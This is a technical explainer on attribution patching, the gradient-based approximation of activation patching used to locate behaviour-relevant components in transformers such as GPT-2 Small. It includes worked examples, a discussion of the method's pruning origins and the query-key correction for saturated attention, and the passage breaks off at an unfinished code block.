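# Attribution patching: estimating activation-patching effects from gradients

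## Activation patching and what it costs

Attribution patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter for a given behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, use it mostly on transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. It approximates a slower technique, activation patching, in which a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a single internal value with the value it took on a second input, lets the run finish, and measures how much the output changes. Making these replacements one by one becomes impractical in large models, so Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed using gradients to estimate the results of all of them at once.

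### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one number, a logit, for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Between input and output, the model keeps one vector per token position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token and its position, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the field's standard 12-layer test model, it has 768 entries at each position.

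Layers come in two kinds, which alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel (12 in GPT-2 Small). Each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position $i$: a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$, which help determine where information comes from, and a value $v_i$, which determines what the head copies. The head takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j \le i$, then applies a softmax over those scores to get the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. It applies a linear map to the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

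The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and adds the result to the stream along its own direction. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, that is 3,072 neurons per layer.

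Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream vector before each layer uses it, and again before the model computes its logits. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Every step is linear except the division, which makes the influence of any one contribution to the stream depend on the size of everything else in it.

Any of these quantities can be a node, the unit that a researcher patches. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each query, key, value and head output, or each neuron, as a separate node at every token position, so one head's queries at the fifth and sixth tokens are two nodes.

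### One patch on one sentence

The usual demonstration comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, including three "name movers", which attend to the indirect object from the last position and copy its name into the output. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task, citing its single-token answers, templates that vary along controlled dimensions, and the existing literature available for comparison.

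A patch needs a second prompt and a metric, which is a single number computed from the output. Nanda pairs the sentence above, the clean prompt, with a corrupted prompt that differs in one word: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the answer is "John". The metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, uses "shops" in place of "store" and reports values that work out to 3.337 on the clean prompt and −3.202 on the corrupted one. The logit difference is the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, so 3.337 means that the model gives "Mary" about 28 times the probability of "John".

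The procedure then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at the chosen node overwrite the activation with the saved clean one. Let every later layer recompute, and read the metric.

Patching the residual stream at the third name (the one after the comma) before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean run, because the two prompts differ only in that token. The metric rises from its corrupted value of −3.202 to its clean value of 3.337. Patching any of the ten positions before the third name changes nothing, in any layer, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations there are identical in both runs. The tutorial patches each of the 15 positions in all 12 layers, averages over eight prompts,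 and rescales the result so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery of the clean logit difference. In the early layers, the patches that matter are at the third name. Around layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero), this shifts to the final token.

That location fits what Wang and colleagues found by other means. Four heads in those layers, which they call S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When they replaced the outputs of all four heads together with outputs from sentences in which the subject and indirect object had swapped roles, the average logit difference almost completely reversed, from 3.55 to −3.16.

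### Two directions

The steps above copied clean values into a corrupted run. A researcher can equally copy corrupted values into a clean run, and so it helps to have names that cover both cases. The base run is the one that the researcher intervenes on; the source run supplies the replacement. Write $m$ for the metric, $x_b$ and $x_s$ for the base and source inputs, and $n(x)$ for the activation of node $n$ on input $x$. The patch effect is then

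$$E(n) = m\big(x_b \mid n \leftarrow n(x_s)\big) - m(x_b),$$

the metric of the base run with that one node overwritten, minus the metric of the base run left alone. Denoising takes a corrupted base and a clean source, and tests whether the node's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising takes a clean base and a corrupted source, and tests whether the clean value is necessary to keep it. The literature uses both. Nanda's post mostly denoises, whereas Kramár and colleagues noise, so the two take their base runs from opposite ends.

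Noising and denoising are not mirror images. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two tiny circuits to show why. A component C computes "A and B" in one circuit and "A or B" in the other. In both circuits, A and B are on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run, and only A is patched.

| Circuit | Noising A (B stays at 1) | Denoising A (B stays at 0) |
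|---|---|---|
| C = A and B | C falls from 1 to 0 | C stays at 0 |
| C = A or B | C stays at 1 | C rises from 0 to 1 |

Noising reveals A's effect in the "and" circuit but not in the "or" circuit, and denoising does the reverse. Both measurements are exact. They differ because A's effect depends on B's state, which the base run sets.

Both structures occur in real models. An "and" occurs when one component needs another's output. For example, a neuron may fire for "Prize" only if an earlier head has moved "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". The standard example of an "or" is the name movers in IOI. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been inactive took over the copying. Judging by that number alone, one would conclude that the name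 movers hardly matter. Heimersheim and Nanda think that such backups usually weaken a component's visible effect without hiding it, and they cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

### What a patch effect shows

A large patch effect is causal evidence, because the output changed when only this node was changed directly. But the effect measures a difference between two prompts, so whatever they share cancels out. For example, the IOI pair above can't show how GPT-2 Small predicts that a name should come next, because the model does this in both runs. This is largely the point of the method, since it isolates one behaviour from the many others that any sentence triggers, but a different corruption can therefore pick out different nodes.

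Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much difference this makes. They patched every attention head in GPT-2 Small and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over heads. With logit difference as the metric, they detected one of the three name movers when they corrupted IOI sentences by swapping the second mention of the subject for the other name. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Their intuition is that swapping the second mention traces information about which name is the indirect object, while corrupting the first two names traces where the model handles the names themselves.

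The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the input. Some add random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of swapping the words. In a test of factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as word swaps. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur on real text, and they recommend swapping words wherever a suitable swap exists.

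The choice of metric can also hide a node. Some heads in GPT-2 Small, including head 10 in layer 11, reduce the model's preference for the right answer on this task. Zhang and Nanda's word-swap experiment detected this head when the metric was logit difference, but not when it was the probability of the right name. That probability was already down to 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The head scored −0.022, which didn't reach the detection threshold of −0.027. Logit difference has no such floor. It also ignores any component that raises both names' logits equally, which is usually what an experimenter wants.

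Logit difference also has a weakness. In a symmetric pair like this one, a patch that damages the model so badly that it gives both names equal logits moves the metric from about −3 to 0. On the rescaled measure, that looks like half of a full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust this metric most, but they advise checking the two logits individually and computing several metrics, since each takes almost no extra compute once the forward pass is done.

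Finally, $E(n)$ measures the effect of patching one node, and these effects need not add up to the effect of patching several nodes together. When Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. Patch effects also don't show how the nodes connect, or what any of them does on text unlike the prompts in the experiment.

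### The cost

The third step of the procedure is a complete forward pass, one run of the model from input to output, and it gives the effect of one node on one prompt pair. The tutorial's residual-stream sweep of 12 layers and 15 positions takes 180 patched runs per pair, which is little computation for a model as small as GPT-2 Small. Finer nodes require many more runs. Patching the output of each of the model's 144 heads at each position takes 2,160 runs, and patching every neuron at each position takes about 553,000. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda's figures imply 120,000 runs for the heads alone.

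In large models, the number of passes becomes unmanageable. Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to Kramár and colleagues. Each node would need its own pass through the full model, so at a thousand passes per second, a single prompt pair would take a month. One pair can give misleading results, so researchers prefer to average over many. Kramár and colleagues used 120 pairs for a cut-down version of IOI. Running that many on Chinchilla 70B at the same rate would take ten years.

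Nanda concedes that a patient experimenter would not do it this way. They could patch a head at all positions together and split the effect by position only if the total is large, or start with whole layers and then patch smaller parts. This saves a lot of computation, but a coarse patch can miss a group whose members have large effects of opposite sign. It would be better to estimate the effect of every node roughly, using a method that takes little compute, and keep exact patching for the nodes with the largest estimated effects.

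Gradients can supply such a figure. Suppose we change one number inside the base run, such as a single neuron's activation at a single position, by a tiny amount and let the later layers respond. The resulting change in the metric, divided by the change in that number, is the slope of the metric with respect to it. If the slope is 2, increasing the number by 0.01 raises the logit difference by about 0.02. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all the numbers in question.

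A single backward pass computes all the slopes, so the nudges don't have to be made one by one. It starts from the metric and works back towards the input, using the chain rule at each layer to combine the slopes for the layer's outputs with the sensitivity of those outputs to the layer's inputs. Training uses the same procedure to compute slopes for the model's parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed and the slopes needed are those for the activations. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, however many nodes there are. The slopes describe how the metric responds to small changes from the base run, but a patch may change an activation by a large amount.

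## How one backward pass estimates every patch

Attribution patching (AtP) assumes that the slope of the metric with respect to an activation stays constant between the activation's base and source values. It estimates the patch effect by multiplying the slope at the base run by the change in the activation. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0.5 in the base run and 2.5 in the source run, and the slope at the base run is 0.3, the estimate is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Once the backward pass has computed the slopes, the estimates require only subtraction, multiplication and addition.

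### The estimate

Fix the base input $x_b$ and a node $n$, and write $f_n(z)$ for the metric when the model runs on $x_b$ with that node set to the value $z$:

$$f_n(z) = m\big(x_b \mid n \leftarrow z\big).$$

Only the node and whatever depends on it can change. Setting the node to the value it already has changes nothing, so $f_n(n(x_b)) = m(x_b)$, and the exact patch effect is the difference between two values of $f_n$:

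$$E(n) = f_n\big(n(x_s)\big) - f_n\big(n(x_b)\big).$$

A Taylor expansion describes a smooth function near a point by its value there, plus a term for its slope, plus further terms for its curvature. Around the base value,

$$f_n(z) = f_n\big(n(x_b)\big) + \big(z - n(x_b)\big)^\top \nabla f_n\big(n(x_b)\big) + \text{higher-order terms},$$

where $\nabla f_n$ is the gradient with respect to the node's entries. Setting $z = n(x_s)$, subtracting the first term and dropping the higher-order terms leaves the attribution patching estimate:

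$$\hat E(n) = \big(n(x_s) - n(x_b)\big)^\top \nabla f_n\big(n(x_b)\big).$$

A query in GPT-2 Small has 64 entries, so its estimate is a dot product, the sum of each entry's change times its slope. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the same formula and defines the estimation error as the exact effect minus the estimate. This error is the sum of the terms that the estimate drops, and the largest of them usually involves the second derivative.

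A node with the same activation in both runs gets an estimate of zero, which is correct. In the IOI pair, this applies to every node at the ten positions before the third name. A node also gets an estimate of zero if its slope is zero, however much its activation changes. That estimate may be badly wrong, because a function that is flat at the base value (saturated) may become steep as the activation moves away from that value.

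Some metrics make every slope zero at the unpatched base run. One is the KL divergence between the original and patched output distributions, which researchers often use to measure how far a patch moves the model's predictions. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so the base run is a minimum, where a smooth function has zero slope in every direction. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point this out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and instead use task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference.

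The estimate also depends on where a researcher places the node. Overwriting a neuron's input (the weighted sum that enters its nonlinear function) has the same effect as overwriting its output with the corresponding value. But an estimate at the input treats both the nonlinear function and everything after it as linear. An estimate at the output avoids approximating the nonlinear function, which is why Kramár and colleagues patch neurons there.

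### Why one backward pass is enough

One backward pass is enough for all the nodes, even though $f_n$ is a different function for each node. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) defines a single function that covers all of them. For nodes numbered from 1 to $N$, let $\delta_i$ be the source value of node $i$ minus its base value. Let $F(t_1, \dots, t_N)$ be the metric when the model runs on the base input with $t_i \delta_i$ added to each node $i$ and later layers recomputed as usual.

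With every $t_i$ at zero, this is the base run. With $t_i = 1$ and the others at zero, it is the patch of node $i$. So the exact effects and the estimates are

$$E_i = F(0, \dots, 1, \dots, 0) - F(0, \dots, 0), \qquad \hat E_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(0, \dots, 0),$$

with the 1 in position $i$. To find all the exact effects, a researcher has to evaluate $F$ at $N$ points besides the base run, and each takes a forward pass. The estimates are all slopes of one function at one point, and backpropagation computes those together.

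It can do this because nodes share most of the calculation. Let $r_\ell$ be the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and $g_\ell$ the gradient of the metric with respect to it. The layer adds its output to the stream, so $r_{\ell+1}$ is $r_\ell$ plus a function of $r_\ell$, and the chain rule gives

$$g_\ell = g_{\ell+1} + J_\ell^\top g_{\ell+1},$$

where $J_\ell$ is the matrix of slopes of the layer's output with respect to its input. The first term is the influence that travels straight along the stream, and the second is the influence that goes through the layer. Starting from the metric, the backward pass applies this step once per layer. On the way through a layer, it also produces the gradients for the queries, keys, values and neurons inside.

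Kramár and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over paths from a node to the output, with one path for each set of later layers the node's influence can pass through. A node with ten layers after it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such paths, and the backward pass sums them in ten steps.

Attribution patching only has to save these gradients as the pass computes them. The whole procedure is:

```
source = forward(model, x_source)     # save every node's activation
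base   = forward(model, x_base)       # save every node's activation
grad   = backward(metric(base))       # save the gradient at every node

for each node n:
    estimate[n] = sum((source[n] - base[n]) * grad[n])
```

The same code works for noising and denoising, with the two prompts swapped. Swapping them also changes the point at which the gradient is computed, so the two sets of estimates may not be mirror images, and neither may the exact effects.

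### A worked example

Suppose a network has two nodes, $a$ and $b$, neither of which feeds into the other, and that the metric is

$$m = 2a + ab.$$

In the base run $a = 1$ and $b = -0.2$, so $m = 1.8$. In the source run $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$. At the base values, the slope with respect to $a$ is $2 + b = 1.8$, and the slope with respect to $b$ is $a = 1$. Patching changes $a$ by −0.6 and $b$ by 0.3, so the estimates are

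$$\hat E(a) = -0.6 \times 1.8 = -1.08, \qquad \hat E(b) = 0.3 \times 1 = 0.3.$$

The exact patches match these estimates. With $a = 0.4$ and $b$ unchanged, the metric is 0.72, or 1.08 below its base value. With $b = 0.1$ and $a$ unchanged, it is 2.1, or 0.3 above its base value. The estimates are exact because the metric is linear in each variable when the other is fixed.

Patching both nodes together gives a different picture:

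| Patch | Estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ alone | −1.08 | −1.08 |
| $b$ alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $a$ and $b$ together | −0.78 | −0.96 |

The joint estimate, the sum of the two single-node estimates, is off by −0.18. This error is the interaction term, the product of the two changes (−0.6 × 0.3). Neither single-node estimate includes it because each holds the other node at its base value.

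Products like $ab$ are common in transformers, because attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. In Nanda's example, a name mover head in IOI finds the right name by combining a query, which carries information about which name is repeated, with keys, which carry information about where each name appears. If two prompts differ in both, patching only the query or only the keys may have little effect, whether the patching is exact or estimated.

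Attribution patching is also exact for the "and" and "or" circuits from the previous section. For inputs of 0 and 1, "A and B" equals $AB$, and "A or B" equals $A + B - AB$. Both formulas are linear in A when B is fixed, so attribution patching reproduces all four results in that section's table. These include the two cases in which patching A has no effect, so attribution patching shares the blind spots of single-node patching.

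Nanda suggests that researchers who already know some of the nodes involved patch those in first and take the gradient in the partly patched run. In the example, patching $b$ raises the metric by 0.3 and increases the slope with respect to $a$ from 1.8 to 2.1. The estimate for $a$ becomes −1.26, and adding the 0.3 from patching $b$ gives the correct joint effect of −0.96. However, every such change to the base run requires new gradients.

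Interactions between nodes matter when researchers judge a set of nodes together but, as Zhang and Wang point out, they don't affect the ranking of nodes patched one at a time. Any pair of nodes may interact, so the compute needed to measure every interaction grows with the square of the number of nodes.

### Which estimates can be added

Within a layer, the estimate for a group of nodes is the sum of the estimates for its members. A dot product is a sum over entries, so the estimate for patching a head's output at every position at once is the sum of its estimates at the separate positions. The same holds for the heads in a layer. Their outputs add up to the layer's output, and they all enter the residual stream at the same point, so they share one gradient $g$. If $\delta_h$ is the change in what head $h$ adds to the stream, then

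$$\Big(\sum_h \delta_h\Big)^\top g = \sum_h \delta_h^\top g.$$

The left side is the estimate for patching the whole attention layer, and the right side is the sum of the estimates for its heads. An MLP layer's estimate is likewise the sum of its neurons' estimates. Nanda's code therefore stores the product of change and gradient for every entry of every activation and adds up the entries that make up each node. A researcher can start with whole layers, then split the important ones into heads and positions without running the model again.

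This holds for the estimates but not for exact effects, even within one layer, because later layers may respond to two changes together in a way they don't respond to either alone. The −0.78 in the example is the first-order estimate for patching $a$ and $b$ together, but it differs from the exact effect.

Adding estimates across layers goes wrong for another reason, even in a perfectly linear network. Suppose node $u$ is in layer 7, node $v$ is in layer 8, $v = 3u$, and the metric is $u + v$. In the base run, $u = 1$ and $v = 3$, so the metric is 4. In the source run, $u$ and $v$ are both 0.

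The slope with respect to $u$ includes $u$'s direct influence on the metric (1) and its influence through $v$ (3), so the estimate for $u$ is −1 × 4 = −4. The estimate for $v$ is −3 × 1 = −3. Both estimates are exact, but they sum to −7, while patching both nodes changes the metric by only −4, from 4 to 0. The sum counts the fall in $v$ twice, once as an effect of patching $u$ and once from patching $v$ itself.

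In terms of $F$, the sum correctly predicts the effect of adding both changes, which would push $v$ down to −3. A joint patch instead overwrites $v$ with its source value of 0, regardless of $u$. Adding the estimate for a value vector to the estimate for the same head's output causes the same double counting, because the value feeds the output.

To see which connections carry an effect, Syed and colleagues compute the same product for pairs of nodes. They multiply the change in what the earlier node adds to the residual stream by the gradient at the later node's input.

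### How much computation this saves

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads each, so patching every head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much compute. The multiplications at the end of attribution patching add almost no compute, because their number is proportional to the number of activations, whereas a forward pass multiplies by every weight matrix.

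Attribution patching takes about four passes no matter how finely the model is divided, so it reduces compute more when the nodes are smaller. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, which makes about 31 million neuron nodes on the same prompt. Patching them all would take nearly 8 million times as much compute as estimating their effects. These ratios compare estimation with the most laborious way of patching, and they exclude verification, the exact patching of the top-ranked nodes. Verifying the top 1,000 nodes on one prompt pair takes 1,000 forward passes, far more than the estimates require.

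### Averaging over prompt pairs

The model has to run four passes for each prompt pair. At a thousand passes per second, the estimates for 120 pairs on Chinchilla 70B would take about half a second, while patching every neuron would take ten years.

Because each node belongs to one token position, averaging makes sense only if that position plays the same role in every prompt. Kramár and colleagues ensure this by filling in templates. For their reduced IOI set, they draw three different names in order from a list of six, which gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 pairs. For a second set, in which the model must choose between "a" and "an", they pair ten objects that take "a" with ten that take "an".

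They define a node's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect. To estimate it, however, they take absolute values first and average afterwards:

$$c(n) = \Big|\operatorname{mean}_k E_k(n)\Big|, \qquad \hat c(n) = \operatorname{mean}_k \big|\hat E_k(n)\big|,$$

where $k$ runs over the prompt pairs. The reason is that a node may raise the metric on some pairs and lower it on others. Suppose that a node has exact effects of 1.0 and −0.6 on two pairs, so that its average effect is 0.2. If the estimates are 0.8 and −0.8, each is off by only 0.2, but their average is 0 and the node drops to the bottom of the ranking. The average of their absolute values is 0.8. That is four times too high, but a researcher who then patches the node exactly will discover the true figure.

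This choice accepts some false positives to avoid false negatives. Kramár and colleagues found that positive and negative effects often cancel across IOI prompts, but they didn't measure how many false negatives the absolute values prevent. The score also doesn't show whether a node helps or hurts the right answer, though anyone who needs to know can compute the signed average from the same estimates.

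Whichever formula is used, averaging over a large set of prompts can hide a node that matters a great deal on only a few of them, because its average effect is small. Kramár and colleagues saw a few nodes that had a real effect only when one particular name appeared.

### Where the method came from

The product of an activation and its gradient was already in use for making neural networks smaller and faster. Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015), in *PerforatedCNNs*, sped up image-recognition networks by skipping the computation at some positions in the image and filling each gap with the nearest computed value. To choose which positions to skip, they estimated how much the training loss would change if they replaced a single output $V$ with zero. To first order, the size of that change is

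$$\left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial V} V \right|.$$

This is the absolute value of an attribution patching estimate, with zero as the source value and the loss as the metric. They summed it over all the outputs at a position and averaged it over the training images.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, independently arrived at the same score and used it to decide which feature maps (the output channels of a layer) to delete. They noted that a trained network's gradients average nearly zero over the data, so the signed score does too. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, had therefore ignored the first-order term and used second derivatives. Molchanov and colleagues kept the first-order term but took its absolute value on each example, which measures how strongly the loss depends on a feature map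 in either direction. In their implementation, scoring feature maps by Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long.

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) brought the score to transformers. They multiplied each attention head's output by a mask variable, equal to 1 in the normal model and 0 if they removed the head, and took the slope of the loss with respect to the mask. By the chain rule, that slope is the dot product of the head's output with its gradient. They too found it crucial to take absolute values before averaging. They deleted heads in order of this score and saw no noticeable loss of performance after removing up to 20% of the heads in a translation model and up to 40% of those in BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Work on pruning still uses the score. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025),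 for example, combines it with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention.

In Michel and colleagues' experiments, this order worked better than ranking the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. The estimates concerned the loss, while the measurements were changes in translation quality or accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate than the measurements. The effect of removing one head also doesn't determine the effect of removing many together.

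Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022, after a colleague, Chris Olah, suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. The new element was taking the replacement value from a closely matched prompt. This preserves whatever in a head's output helps the model recognise English or expect a name, which replacing the output with zero would remove. Nanda knew of no earlier gradient method for approximating the effects of such small, controlled changes.

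Nanda's post also describes a version for attention weights that needs no second prompt. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, which gives the pruning score with its sign restored. This version works on any text but lacks the control that a matched prompt provides.

Nanda called the project incomplete and offered the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers would then test with exact patching or more rigorous methods. In that role, false negatives do more harm than false positives, because researchers may never check a node with a low estimate, while checking an overrated node wastes only one forward pass per prompt pair. In 2026, Zhang and Wang described attribution patching as a standard tool for locating behaviour in language models, including in software that searches for circuits automatically.

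## Saturated attention and the query-key correction

Attribution patching misses a node when a nonlinear function is flat around its input in the base run and the patch moves that input across a steep part. Nanda lists three places where this saturation can occur in a transformer: an attention weight close to 0 or 1, a neuron far into the flat negative range of its activation function, and the log probability of a token that the model already predicts with confidence. Kramár and colleagues found that saturated attention produced many false negatives in practice. Their QK fix recomputes one step of the model exactly and linearises only what comes after it.

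### One key and its sigmoid

Take one attention head and its query at one position. Write $s_j$ for its score at position $j$ (the dot product with the key there, divided by a constant) and $A_j$ for the resulting attention weight. Now patch the key at a single position $t$. For this query only $s_t$ changes, so the other exponentials in the softmax add up to a constant, and

$$A_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_t} + \sum_{j \neq t} e^{s_j}} = \sigma(u_t), \qquad u_t = s_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} e^{s_j},$$

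where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The quantity $u_t$ is the log odds of the weight, $\log \frac{A_t}{1 - A_t}$, and it rises by exactly as much as the score does. The slope of the curve is $A_t(1 - A_t)$. It peaks at 0.25, where the weight is one half, and shrinks towards zero at both ends.

Suppose the log odds are −6 in the base run and the source key would raise them to 2. The head's attention weight on position $t$ would then rise from 0.0025 to 0.881, an increase of 0.878. But the slope at the base value is only about 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of 8 in the log odds gives an estimated increase of 0.020, which is more than 40 times too small.

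With the two runs swapped, the base log odds are 2, the slope there is 0.105, and the estimate is −0.840 against a true change of −0.878. The same pair of prompts can therefore produce a severe false negative in one direction of patching and a good estimate in the other. Other starting points and distances give other errors:

| Log odds, base to source | Weight, base to source | Estimated change | Exact change |
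|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to 2 | 0.0025 to 0.881 | 0.020 | 0.878 |
| 2 to −6 | 0.881 to 0.0025 | −0.840 | −0.878 |
| −6 to 6 | 0.0025 to 0.9975 | 0.030 | 0.995 |
| 0 to 6 | 0.5 to 0.9975 | 1.500 | 0.498 |
| −0.85 to 0.85 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.356 | 0.400 |

Swapping the runs doesn't help when the log odds move from −6 to 6, because the curve is flat at both ends. A move from 0 to 6 starts where the curve is steepest, so the estimated rise in the weight is 1.5, which is impossible. Such overestimates do less harm than underestimates because exact patching reveals them. Nanda expected the method to work well for incremental changes. When a weight goes from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, the estimate is only 11% too low.

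The starting weight also determines how far a score must rise before the weight becomes large. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that for a small weight $\alpha$ this distance is about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.0025 it is about 6, which takes the log odds from −6 to 0 and the weight to one half. Small starting weights are common in long prompts. A head that spread its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens would give each a weight of 0.001, or log odds of −6.9, so even a key that could attract all of the head's attention would start on the flat part of the curve.

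### Recomputing the weights for a query

Attribution patching in its plain form linearises everything that follows the patched query or key, beginning with the softmax. The QK fix of Kramár and colleagues moves the starting point of the linear approximation to the attention weights. Write $A_{ij}$ for the weight that the query at position $i$ gives to position $j$, and

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

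for the slope of the metric with respect to that weight in the base run, which the usual backward pass supplies. The head copies its values in proportion to its weights, so $G_{ij}$ is the rate at which the metric changes as the head copies more from position $j$.

For queries, the correction takes three steps:

1. From the usual forward and backward passes, keep the source queries, the base keys and attention weights, and $G$.
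2. In each head, combine the source queries with the base keys and apply the softmax, which gives patched weights $A'_{ij}$.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by its slope, and add up the products for each query.

In symbols, the corrected estimate for the query at position $i$ is

$$\hat E_{\text{QK}}(q_i) = \sum_j \big(A'_{ij} - A_{ij}\big)\, G_{ij}.$$

Patching a query usually changes all its scores at once, so its weights don't follow a single sigmoid. The correction still works because it evaluates the full softmax. The query at position $i$ affects only its own row of weights, $A_{i1}, A_{i2}, \dots$, so one extra attention calculation, using source queries and base keys, gives the patched weights for every query node in the head. This takes about as much compute as the attention calculation in an ordinary forward pass.

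### Keys without the cubic cost

Keys are harder. Every query at position $t$ or later uses the key at position $t$, so patching that key changes one score in each of those queries' rows. Through the softmax, it then changes every weight in the row. If $A^{(t)}_{ij}$ denotes the weights after patching key $t$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat E_{\text{QK}}(k_t) = \sum_i \sum_j \big(A^{(t)}_{ij} - A_{ij}\big)\, G_{ij}.$$

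Computing this directly requires a new table of attention weights for every key. A prompt of $T$ tokens has $T$ keys, and each table has up to $T$ rows of $T$ weights, so the work grows as $T^3$. For 1,024 tokens, that is on the order of a billion weights per head, compared with a million in an ordinary forward pass.

Kramár and colleagues reduce the work to $T^2$ by using the fact that the weights on the other positions keep their proportions. Consider one query again and drop the index $i$. When $s_t$ changes, the exponentials for the other positions stay the same and only the total that divides them changes. The weights on those positions all shrink or grow by the same factor, $(1 - A'_t)/(1 - A_t)$, because they must still add up to whatever position $t$ leaves over. Subtracting the base weight gives

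$$A'_j - A_j = -\lambda_t A_j \quad (j \neq t), \qquad A'_t - A_t = \lambda_t (1 - A_t), \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{A'_t - A_t}{1 - A_t}.$$

Let $\text{onehot}(t)$ be the vector with a 1 at position $t$ and zeros elsewhere. Then both cases fit in one line:

$$A' - A = \lambda_t \big(\text{onehot}(t) - A\big).$$

So whatever the source key does to the score, the vector of weight changes always points in the same direction, and only its length $\lambda_t$ depends on the patch. Multiplying by the slopes and adding up leaves

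$$(A' - A)^\top G = \lambda_t (G_t - b), \qquad b = \sum_j A_j G_j.$$

The number $b$ is the average slope, weighted by the base attention. It is the same for every key, so the method computes it once per query. For each key, the method then needs only the new attention weight, which it gets by adding the change in score to the log odds and applying the sigmoid. Each query-key pair takes a fixed number of operations, and there are at most $T^2$ pairs.

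The plain estimate has almost the same form. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the slope of the output with respect to an attention score, which simplifies to $A_t(G_t - b)$. If the patch changes the score by $\Delta s_t$, one query's contributions to the two estimates for the key are

$$\text{plain: } A_t\, \Delta s_t\, (G_t - b), \qquad \text{corrected: } \frac{A'_t - A_t}{1 - A_t}\, (G_t - b).$$

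The correction replaces only the leading factor, $A_t(1 - A_t)\Delta s_t$, with $A'_t - A_t$. The two factors are nearly equal when the change in score is very small.

In the same numerical example, suppose the query is at position 3 of a three-token prompt, and patching the key at position 2 raises the log odds there from −6 to 2. The other base weights and the slopes are made up for illustration.

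| Position | Base weight | Patched weight | Change | Slope $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7975 | 0.0953 | −0.7022 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.8808 | 0.8783 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.2000 | 0.0239 | −0.1761 | 1 |

Multiplying the changes by the slopes gives 3 × 0.8783 − 0.1761 = 2.459. The short formula gives the same answer without using the patched weights at positions 1 and 3. Here $b$ = 0.207, so $G_t - b$ = 2.793, and $\lambda_t$ = 0.8783/0.9975 = 0.8805. Their product is 2.459. The plain estimate has 0.0025 × 8, or about 0.020, in place of $\lambda_t$ and gives 0.055.

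For all the keys in a head, the calculation looks like this, where each line acts on every position $t$ at once:

```
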